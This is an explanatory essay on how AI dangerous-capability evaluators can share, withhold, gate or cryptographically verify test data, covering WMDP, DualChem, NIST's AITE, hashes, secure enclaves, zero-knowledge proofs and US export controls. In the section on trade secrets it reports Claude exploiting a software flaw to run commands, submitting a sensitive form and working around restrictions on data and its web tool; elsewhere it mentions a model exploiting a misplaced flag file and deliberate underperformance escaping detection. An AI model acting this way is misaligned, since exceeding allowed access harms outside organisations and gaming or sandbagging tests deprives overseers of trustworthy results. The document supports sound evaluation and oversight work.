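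Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose to write test questions they could publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, they released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that had cost more than $200,000 to develop. They objected to the private tests in use at the time because other researchers couldn't use them to study or reduce the danger, and because each test covered so few routes to harm that a model could do badly on it and still be dangerous in some other way.

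Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general science at the bottom and directly dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon, at the top. They drew their questions from the middle level. Academics and consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, or components of it. A cybersecurity question, for example, might cover one component of a cyberweapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material to comply with US export controls. They also left out some areas of biology, including further detail on how someone might release a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

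So the public got every question that survived the screening, along with the code. The drawback is that WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A high score therefore can't establish whether a capable model is dangerous, which a developer usually needs to know before releasing it.

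WMDP has been more useful for research on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. Li and colleagues intended this use, and researchers still use it this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested a new unlearning method on two small open models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, and compared the resulting WMDP scores with those from an established method. The researchers didn't need approval to do this, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

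Researchers developing safeguards need a shared set of questions and can accept ones that test dangerous capabilities somewhat indirectly. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs questions that test those capabilities more directly, and these have to stay private.

### Tests that must stay unseen

Evaluators may need to withhold even harmless questions to prevent contamination. Unlike hazard, this reason no longer applies once they retire the test, so they can then publish any questions they withheld only to keep it valid.

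Both reasons apply to DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Experts curated its 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 models on the test. The models were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale's head of policy said the company withheld the data so that models would never have seen it. The questions remain private, although a Scale researcher loosely described one about synthesising a protein.

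With 600 questions, the standard error of a 50% score is about 2 percentage points, so the gap between typical and top models isn't due to chance. The 67% score is harder to interpret. Scale wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but accuracy alone doesn't measure that. The benefit also depends on how well novices do without the model, and FedScoop's account gives no human scores.

A second finding, which is easier to interpret, is that models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Readers can learn something about how current safeguards work from these results without seeing any of the questions.

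The more people use a test, the harder it is to keep secret. If Scale queried the 30 models through APIs, every company involved could have read the questions. An agreement not to train on the questions would help, but Scale would have trouble confirming that everyone kept it.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which began in July 2026, offers a more permanent arrangement. NIST (2026) invites organisations to submit private datasets, each with a task to perform on it, and developers to submit models. NIST runs the tests itself, keeps the data private and publishes a leaderboard showing each model's name, the dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material.

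AITE doesn't yet test dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the programme started with results from one model. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance elsewhere on the basis of so few tasks. But the same arrangement could work for chemistry or biology, and NIST plans eventually to make AITE secure enough for sensitive government data.

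### Trade secrets and security details

In October 2026 Anthropic reported several ways in which Claude had acted improperly on real systems during tests and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations and many details. Anthropic says that publishing them could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and that the organisations had asked it not to. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

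The public therefore got a description of each type of behaviour, while the agencies learned of their own cases and the White House received a briefing. This division seems sensible, because the people who could fix the flaws needed the details and most other readers mainly needed to know what Claude had done. But outsiders have to accept Anthropic's assessment that the cases had minimal impact. The argument for secrecy also weakens once an organisation has repaired its system. Anthropic could then publish the technical details without naming the organisation.

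Trade secrets are a weaker reason. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because it didn't want to help rival developers. Disclosure would have harmed Anthropic, but the public bears much of the risk from faster and less predictable AI development. A company is entitled to protect its training methods, but it also has an interest in calling an embarrassing result a trade secret, so someone else should check its redactions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions, which at least gives outsiders a policy to hold the company to.

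### Depositing data with a gatekeeper

Evaluators can deposit sensitive data with a gatekeeper, an outside body that decides who may see it and on what terms. This is a middle option between publishing the data and withholding it entirely.

Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, so that nobody can buy the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes an October 2025 paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses AI had created in this screening and helped to repair them. Screening companies and other researchers needed the data to check the repair, but the same data could help someone trying to get a dangerous order through. The *Science* team published the paper, deposited the sensitive data with a gatekeeper and arranged for access in tiers.

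The institute in the invented case could use a gatekeeper in the same way. It would give the gatekeeper its 250 transcripts, sorted by how much an attacker could learn from each. A researcher who wanted transcripts would have to say who she was, where she worked and what she wanted to find out. The gatekeeper would check this, perhaps ask an expert whether a less sensitive set would do, and release the transcripts under an agreement that forbade sharing them. The gatekeeper might require only a confirmed identity for transcripts of failed attempts, but a visit to a secure room for those of complete break-ins.

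A gatekeeper's main advantage over the developer is that it has no product to defend, so it has less reason to turn away critics. It can also keep the data available after the project that produced it ends. But somebody has to pay for the service for as long as the data stays dangerous, and a collection of hazardous material from many tests would be a tempting target for thieves. A cautious gatekeeper may also favour applicants from famous institutions. As with Wybitul's scheme, a credential doesn't show what an applicant intends to do with the data.

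Developers can apply the same idea to reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models, has proposed reporting tiers for biological tests, with detail that varies by reader. Its policy on nuclear risk is more restrictive. In *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum promises to publish material only after experts in the field have reviewed it, because writing about AI and nuclear threats might spread hazardous information or draw attention to it. The Forum's members are the companies under test, so this kind of review is less independent than review by an outside gatekeeper.

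### A decision procedure

In most of these cases the holder of the material divided it up and released some parts more widely than others. An evaluator can do this systematically by asking three questions about each thing it could release:

1. Who would disclosure harm, and how? If the only harm is embarrassment to the developer or the evaluator, publish.
2. Would redaction remove the harm and still leave something worth reading? If so, publish the redacted version.
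3. Would it be enough for a vetted reader to see the rest? If so, use a gatekeeper or gated access. If not, withhold it and say what is missing and why.

The order matters. An evaluator who starts with vetted readers will tend to lock up material that only needed a few lines removed.

Suppose the institute now tests what M knows about a particular toxin. Its staff write 120 questions: 60 on symptoms, treatment and history, 40 on detection and safe handling, and 20 on production. They decide in advance to treat M as dangerous if it can answer at least half of the production questions. The helpful-only version of M correctly answers 48 of the questions on symptoms, treatment and history, 22 on detection and safe handling, and 8 on production. Its overall score is 78 out of 120, or 65%, but it scores only 40% on production.

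| What the institute could release | Who would disclosure harm? | Would redaction remove the harm? | Would a vetted reader suffice? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested system | Potential victims of anything M would help with, including cyberattacks | Partly: the commercial version has safeguards, but they also hide what M knows | Yes | Gated access to the helpful-only version |
| Test items | Potential victims, from the 20 production questions and their answer key; future users of the test, from all 120 | Yes for a few harmless examples; no for the production questions | Yes | Publish the examples and deposit the rest |
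| Transcripts | Potential victims, from the production answers | No, because little would remain of those answers | Yes | Deposit |
| Scores | Potential victims, slightly: attackers learn how M compares with other models | Not needed | Not needed | Publish for each group of questions |
| Verdict | Nobody, beyond the slight harm from the scores | Not needed | Not needed | Publish with the uncertainty |

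The production questions are the hardest to decide about. It is better to leave them unchanged and let a few toxicologists read them through the gatekeeper. The institute could make them safe to publish by asking about neighbouring subjects instead, as WMDP does, but the test would then no longer directly measure whether M knows how to make the toxin.

The institute needs to handle the transcripts carefully even where M was wrong, because any that include the grader's explanation of a mistake give an attacker the correct answer. The 100 transcripts on other subjects do little harm, and the institute could publish them once it retires the test.

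Publishing the scores by group also matters. Readers given only the overall score of 65% might conclude that M was well past the 50% threshold, while readers told only that M scored below the threshold might feel reassured. But with 20 questions, the standard error of a 40% score is √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or about 11 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 61%, so the test was inconclusive and the institute needs more production questions.

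The law sometimes overrides the procedure. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that transcripts may contain legally controlled information, even when everyone involved would trust the reader.

### Can secrecy hide a weak test?

Readers who see only a verdict can't easily tell whether the evaluator withheld the details because they were dangerous or because the test was poor. A developer could publish the same verdict after asking a model 20 careless questions or after spending months on 2,000 good ones. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that legal delays and competitive pressure may lead a lab to restrict its evaluators to US citizens or narrow its biosecurity tests, and readers might not be able to see either change in the result.

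The cases above show that the objection is strong. The result of zero false alarms was less impressive than it sounded because only about 80 of the nuclear prompts were benign. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from Anthropic's description what its 33 bioweapons questions measured.

However, most of the facts that would reveal a weak test are safe to publish. These include how many questions it had, who wrote and checked them, how many attempts the model had, whether it was a helpful-only version, how much effort went into elicitation, how human experts and novices scored, and when the evaluators set the threshold. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a toxin test had 20 production questions. NIST's leaderboard shows the metric and the uncertainty even though outsiders cannot see the data. An evaluator who withholds facts like these on security grounds should have to give a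 specific reason for each.

Developers can also disclose how sure they are of a verdict and what it depends on, which makes it easier for readers to dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the model above CB-1 but below CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, and says the company is somewhat uncertain of this judgement. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict, partly because the new model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier one below CB-2.

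Outsiders can check whether a report includes such facts. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research organisation in Norway, did a review of this kind. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent and verifiable they are and leaving the models themselves aside. (The centre is separate from the American CAISSI, which has halted its own public reports.)

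Reviews of this sort can find a missing sample size, but they can't find a bad question or a mistake that shows up only in the transcripts, like the misplaced file in the invented cyber test. An evaluator that withholds its transcripts from the public should therefore let at least one independent expert read them and publish an opinion on whether the test was sound.

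## How can anyone check a result without access to the tested system?

In UK AISI's April 2026 result, Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This is hard to check because Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so few people could repeat the test. Outsiders can still work out how much they can conclude from the score, and evaluators can make a score easier to check without opening the model to everyone.

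### What 3 out of 10 shows

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of ten. If three attempts succeed, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. It excludes rates that would make this result too unlikely. Three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time at a true rate of 6.7%, and three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time at 65.2%. An attacker would need about 15 attempts per success at the bottom of the range and one or two at the top.

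OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later also finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. With intervals this wide, the two models could still differ a great deal.

AISI also published the average number of steps completed, so readers can work out how far the failed attempts got. An average of 22 steps over ten attempts makes about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, more than half of the 32 needed to finish.

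Other things about the test could change what the score means:

- The model version. AISI's April post names the model but not the checkpoint, and a newer checkpoint later finished 6 of 10.
- The safeguards. The post doesn't say whether any were on, and a refusal would have looked like a failure.
- The tools. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, but the post doesn't describe the software that connected the two.
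- The token budget. AISI did publish this (100 million tokens per attempt), and added that performance was still improving at the limit. A richer attacker might do better.
- The grading. Readers don't learn how AISI decided that the model had completed a step, or whether anyone looked for shortcuts in the transcripts.
- Discarded runs. If a tester made 15 attempts and threw out five failures as technical faults, 3 out of 15 would become 3 out of 10. Nothing suggests that AISI did this, but the score alone can't rule it out.

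### Reporting standards

The easiest remedy is to publish the missing facts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for this, as a standard for the safety reports that developers release with their models. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it to write reports, and critics to judge them. Reed and colleagues compared the three reports from spring 2025 against it. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't formally apply to AISI's attack, although most of the questions in the list above would fit a cyber version.

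The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the conditions evaluators work under, such as their independence and access. These conditions affect how far a reader should trust a report. For example, a reader should know when the developer had to approve the text, as with METR's write-up on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A completed checklist makes omissions visible and commits the evaluator to specific claims that someone may later show to be false. It doesn't prove that a result is right, since every entry is the evaluator's own statement. Completing it takes some staff time and reveals very little that needs to stay secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and findings about how to get past safeguards.

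### A second evaluator

A second evaluator can catch mistakes that the first one missed and so couldn't report. She gets the model from the same developer under similar conditions, then repeats the first test or runs her own. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists benefits of such work, including confirming a developer's claims and adding an independent method.

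Repeating a test mainly reduces the effect of chance, but slowly. Suppose a second team ran AISI's attack ten more times and the model finished four times. The combined result would be 7 out of 20, with an exact interval of 15% to 59%. Narrowing the margin to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 80 attempts, or up to 8 billion tokens at AISI's budget. Repeating a test also repeats its faults. If the second team used the invented institute's practice machines, M would find the same misplaced file. It is usually better for the second team to write some of its own tasks.

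A second opinion from human experts can help check a model's findings. Anthropic uses Claude models to look for unknown security flaws in open-source software, which also tests the models' capabilities because they can't have memorised flaws that nobody had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that human experts had agreed exactly with Claude's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. They wrote that if this rate held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws.

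By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. The firms' severity ratings exactly matched Claude's for 88% of 1,868 findings, almost the same rate as in April. But Claude had rated 302 of these critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 (56%). They rated 189 findings critical in total. The April projection was therefore probably too high for the worst flaws, and the overall agreement rate didn't show this because most findings were less severe.

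The firms work for Anthropic, so a reader still has to trust that payment doesn't affect their ratings. In a model evaluation, both teams also depend on the developer to give them the version it claims to. Using a second team requires another round of access and means more people handle dangerous material.

### Committing to a hidden transcript

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to prove that she hasn't altered a record since a certain date, without showing the record to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

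Suppose the institute wants to commit to the transcript of one successful break-in by M:

1. It saves the transcript in a fixed format, adds a long random number and computes the hash of the whole file.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere it can't later edit, so that nobody can dispute the date, and keeps the file secret.
3. A year later, once secrecy no longer matters, it publishes the file, including the random number.
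4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, this is the file the institute had a year earlier.

The random number matters most when the contents are easy to guess. Without it, if the institute committed to a file containing only "crossed" or "not crossed", anyone could hash both and see which one matched. A random 128-bit number gives each file about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions, too many to try.

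To cheat, the institute would have to prepare two different transcripts with the same hash. For a 224-bit hash this takes about 2¹¹² attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 100 million years.

The institute can also commit to all 250 transcripts and let an outside expert choose which to read in private, so that it can't show her only the flattering ones. If she reads 20 of the 150 successes at random, she has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the 15 in which M took the flag from the misplaced file.

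Even better, the institute can publish a hash of its tasks, threshold and planned number of attempts before the test. It then can't change the threshold unnoticed, and it has to explain any missing runs.

This requires little more than the expert's time and secure storage for the files. But a hash proves only that the institute had the file. The institute could have invented the transcript, so readers still have to trust whoever recorded it.

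### Did Anthropic open its commitments?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of 15 reports and working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files could be empty.

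On 17 July all 15 hashes were still in the post without links. Anthropic may still have been keeping its promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. But one of the reports concerned a flaw in a cryptography library that had become public on the day of the post, so by July there was less reason to keep that report secret. It's unclear from Anthropic's later disclosures whether it has since revealed what the 15 hashes cover, because those disclosures use a different version of the hash function and don't refer to the April list.

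Anthropic keeps other commitments on a public ledger and has opened some of them. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out the ledger to an open-source security mailing list on 23 May, when it was a day old, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic had published details of dozens of the findings behind them.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026) covers one of these, a memory error that Mythos Preview found in Unicorn, a program that imitates computer processors. Anthropic dates the commitment to 9 April and published the finding and the original file on 17 August, so anyone can recompute the hash. The file holds little more than a title and a short description, and its fields for the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it are empty. The model had found the error by reading the code, and according to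 the report, nobody had yet triggered it. The hash shows that Anthropic had this description. Confirmation by the security firm Trail of Bits and the patch that followed in August are better evidence that the flaw was real.

An outsider can confirm only when a hash first appeared in public, which for this one seems to have been 22 May at the earliest. The ledger didn't exist on 9 April, and Anthropic states that its commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash.

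According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger, even when it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the commitments that it never opens. Nearly three weeks after the launch, Garrity found two problems without seeing any of the secret files. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed, and that the ledger lacked a FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement. That flaw now appears on Anthropic's dashboard.

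### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can show that a particular model produced a particular score, which hashes don't, provided the enclave's hardware works as promised. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software running inside the enclave.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other. The developer wants to hide the weights, and the evaluator wants to hide the test items.

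1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and items.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation covering the software and the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
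4. Inside the enclave, the software decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test. It releases one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a user later queries the model in another enclave, the software first checks that its hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

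This establishes which model version and test items were used, and it rules out accidental mix-ups, such as deploying a different version. It doesn't show whether any runs were discarded unless the parties agree to log every run that starts.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which they compressed to 4 bits per weight to make it fit. They ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

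The paper's headline figure is that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this appears to be the figure for an ordinary processor with no enclave. At the paper's prices, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from having to use an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

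At the prototype's speed, one 100-million-token attempt at AISI's attack would take about 630 days and cost $5,800. On the GPU, it would take about six days and cost $120. These figures are for a model far smaller than Mythos Preview. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, but in 2025 such an enclave couldn't span the several GPUs that the largest models require. An attack test also needs a simulated network. If the network runs outside the enclave, the attestation doesn't cover what it sends back to the model.

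Compression is a further problem for capability tests. The enclave can compress the model and attest that the small version came from the large one, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable. In the prototype, the compressed model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions was between 3 and 8 percentage points lower, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the uncompressed model is used. A compressed model could therefore score just below a danger threshold that the original would exceed.

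The hash also doesn't link a result to the released model when evaluators test a helpful-only version, as they should for this kind of test, because that version has different weights from the commercial one. To link them, the developer would have to make one version from the other inside an enclave and attest to that step as well. Schnabl and colleagues think their design could accommodate fine-tuning, but they haven't tried it.

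Users have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have broken enclaves before. Running the test on hardware from several makers gives users a choice of which maker to trust. But it also puts the weights and test items in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak them. When the test items are hazardous, that added risk seems to outweigh the benefit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

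A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. It convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement would be something like "the model with this hash answered 8 of these 20 questions correctly". The proof could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the evaluator publishes the test items or a commitment to them.
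2. The two sides agree on a grading rule and write the whole calculation, from the first token to the final score, as a long series of additions and multiplications. They replace operations that don't fit this form with approximations.
3. The developer runs the model on every question and records all the intermediate values.
4. From these values, the developer's software generates a short proof that every step follows from the committed weights and questions.
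5. A reader checks the proof against the commitments and the score. She doesn't need the weights, the answers or the model.

The developer has to see the test items in the third step unless the two sides use an additional method to hide them, so the technique is a poor fit for secret tests that the developer might train on.

Checking a result can take much less computation than running the model, because verifying a calculation is often easier than doing it. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a developer claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers x and compare A × (B × x) with C × x, which takes only 48 million and will almost always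 expose a wrong C. Real proof systems combine such shortcuts with commitments, so that the checker never sees the tables.

The developer has to generate the proof, which takes far more work than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system, published by South and colleagues in 2024, as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Even if proving took only a thousand times as long as running the model, a proof for the six-day GPU run above would take almost 16 years. Proofs are therefore much more realistic for short multiple-choice tests than for long attacks.

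Readers still have to trust that the agreed calculation matches the real model and that the cryptography is sound. They also need some assurance that the developer didn't commit to a weaker model than the one it plans to release.

### A correct run of a bad test

Enclaves and proofs can show that someone ran a stated test correctly, but not that the test was a good one. Even with a perfect proof, AISI's result would still have an interval of 7% to 65% and come from a network with no active defenders. If the institute had tested M inside an enclave, the chip would have signed a score of 150 out of 250, including the 15 flags from the misplaced file. A hash also wouldn't reveal that a model had underperformed on purpose.

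People have to read the items and transcripts to judge whether the test is sound, so a second evaluator will often be more useful than a proof, even though she requires more trust. The institute should pay for her first, but it should also publish its hashes, since they are nearly free. Enclaves and proofs become worthwhile when experts already accept the test and the dispute is over whether the developer ran it honestly on the right model.

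## Which parts of a test does export-control law restrict?

A second evaluator, or an expert who reads the transcripts in private, can catch mistakes that hashes and enclaves would not reveal. If that person is foreign, US export-control law may stop them from seeing the material, even in the office where the test took place. Whether the law restricts access depends on what the information would help someone make and who receives it.

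### How the rules classify information

Both sets of US rules restrict information according to its content. Just Security explains that it doesn't matter whether an engineer wrote the information, someone copied it from a blueprint or an AI model generated it. If M describes how to make a toxin, the same rules apply as if a chemist had written the answer.

The EAR uses the term "technology" for the information it covers. BIS's *Part 772* defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings and formulas.

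For many items on the Commerce Department's control list, the controls cover only the technology "required" for the item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If methods A, B and C together let a manufacturer reach only 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises that to 400 or more, only D and E are "required". By the same reasoning, a transcript in which M explains how to sterilise glassware doesn't become controlled just because people who make toxins also sterilise glassware. A step peculiar to making a listed toxin probably does count as "required".

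The ITAR's equivalent term is "technical data", which mainly means information required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance or modification of defence articles (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*). It also includes classified information about them, but excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of a system, and information in the public domain. The two regimes are similar partly because the Commerce Department revised many EAR definitions in 2016 to make them consistent with the ITAR (Federal Register, 2016).

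For biology, Bloomfield and colleagues separate the EAR from the ITAR roughly by military purpose. The EAR covers proprietary information about producing toxins such as ricin or pathogens such as Nipah virus, while the ITAR covers agents specifically designed or modified for military use. Information controlled only by the State Department, under the ITAR, isn't subject to the EAR. A single fact therefore normally falls under one regime, but a long transcript can contain some facts covered by the EAR and others covered by the ITAR.

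The rules use the concept of "release" to restrict the transfer of information. BIS counts a foreign person's inspection of an item as a release only if it reveals controlled technology or source code. Telling a British visitor what a controlled transcript contains is therefore a release, but letting him walk past the servers running M is not. The ITAR wording in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* is similar, and it also covers using a password to give a foreign person access to unencrypted data.

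Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if the technology is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard, the keys aren't given to a third party, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain restricted countries. The institute could therefore keep encrypted transcripts on a server in London, but it would need to reassess whether export rules apply before giving anyone there the key.

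For cyber tests, the form of the code also matters. *Above EAR99*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, shows that the EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. If M wrote a controlled attack script, showing the script to a British colleague in Maryland would be an export, but giving him only the compiled program would not. Much attack code may fall outside the controls altogether, but evaluators can't assume that all of it does, because BIS defines "intrusion software" to cover programs that evade monitoring or defeat protections to take data or change how other software runs.

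### Why confidential results miss the exclusions

Both regimes exclude information that is already public, because controlling it would be futile and would hinder research. Most dangerous-capability results don't qualify for this exclusion because evaluators keep them secret.

Under the EAR, unclassified information is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. BIS counts release through libraries, open conferences and public websites as publication. It also counts sending a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the researchers intend to make it public if a journal accepts it. A team may therefore be able to send test transcripts to a Brazilian co-author without a licence if it plans to publish them all, but may need a licence if it plans to keep them private.

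The EAR's exclusion for "fundamental research" has the same effect. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics if the results are ordinarily published and shared broadly and the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Researchers keep the exclusion if a sponsor checks a draft for proprietary information it supplied. They would probably lose it if their contract let a developer block publication for other reasons. Once researchers decide to restrict part of their results, that part becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled information that researchers receive to do the work, such as a developer's hazardous test items.

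The ITAR defines "public domain" more narrowly. The definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists the channels that count, including bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Public release in any other form counts after the responsible US government body has approved it. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Def FRE* shows that fundamental research qualifies only when it takes place at an accredited American institution of higher learning, so research at an AI company or a nonprofit evaluator doesn't qualify.

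Just Security gives three reasons why export controls may apply to M's answers even if M learned everything it knows from public sources. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, or extrapolate beyond them. Some of its training data may not meet the legal requirements for public information, especially the ITAR's stricter ones. And a reply to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone can use the model. A developer would have a stronger case that an answer was already public if it merely repeated a textbook, but someone would have to identify the textbook.

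### An American, a British and a Brazilian evaluator

Suppose a US laboratory runs the invented toxin test, in which 20 of the 120 questions are about production. Three evaluators work in its Maryland office: an American, plus a Briton and a Brazilian who are on temporary visas. The toxin is on the Commerce Department's list, nothing in the test is classified, and the production answers aren't public.

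The American may receive everything, because passing information to her inside the United States isn't an export under the EAR. But if she carries an unencrypted transcript to a conference in London, that is an export even if she never shows it to anyone.

The British evaluator may be able to see the production questions and M's answers without a licence, because the United Kingdom belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. BIS lists 42 member countries, which do not include Brazil, China or Israel. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, certain biological technologies can go to member countries without a licence, but the laboratory would have to confirm that the allowance covers this toxin.

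The Brazilian evaluator would probably need a licence for the same material. One possible exemption is License Exception GOV, which allows transfers for official use to a foreign ministry, agency or international organisation that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. It might cover her if Brazil's health ministry had sent her to join such a programme, but it wouldn't cover her as an ordinary employee of a commercial laboratory.

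Suppose a few questions concern adapting the toxin for military use, so that the ITAR applies. The British evaluator then loses most of his advantage. *§ 126.7 Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* (eCFR) removes the licence requirement for many defence transfers among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the State Department limits this exemption with an Excluded Technology List (Federal Register, 2024), and Bloomfield and colleagues report that the exemptions for close allies do not cover controlled information about biological agents. Both foreign evaluators would therefore need the State Department's authorisation.

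| Material | American | Briton, under the EAR | Brazilian, under the EAR | Either foreigner, under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answer key | Yes | Probably yes | Needs a licence for the production answers, and for any prompt with production details in it | Needs authorisation for anything containing technical data |
| Transcripts | Yes | Probably yes | Needs a licence for the production answers | Needs authorisation for anything containing technical data |
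| Written report | Yes | Probably yes | Yes, if the laboratory leaves out production details | Yes, if the laboratory leaves out technical data |
| Numerical score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A short question usually discloses little, but evaluators often include background in a prompt, such as half of a procedure for M to complete.

Transcripts are harder to classify. M got only 8 of the 20 production questions right, but a wrong answer may contain nothing needed to make the toxin, or it may contain nine correct steps and one mistake. Someone who has the right expertise and may lawfully see the answers has to decide which it is.

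The score is the easiest part of the test to share because "8 out of 20" doesn't help anyone produce a toxin. It therefore isn't "technology", and BIS treats information outside that definition as outside the EAR. For the same reason, it isn't technical data under the ITAR. These exclusions don't depend on publication, so the laboratory can give the score to the Brazilian evaluator and still keep it confidential.

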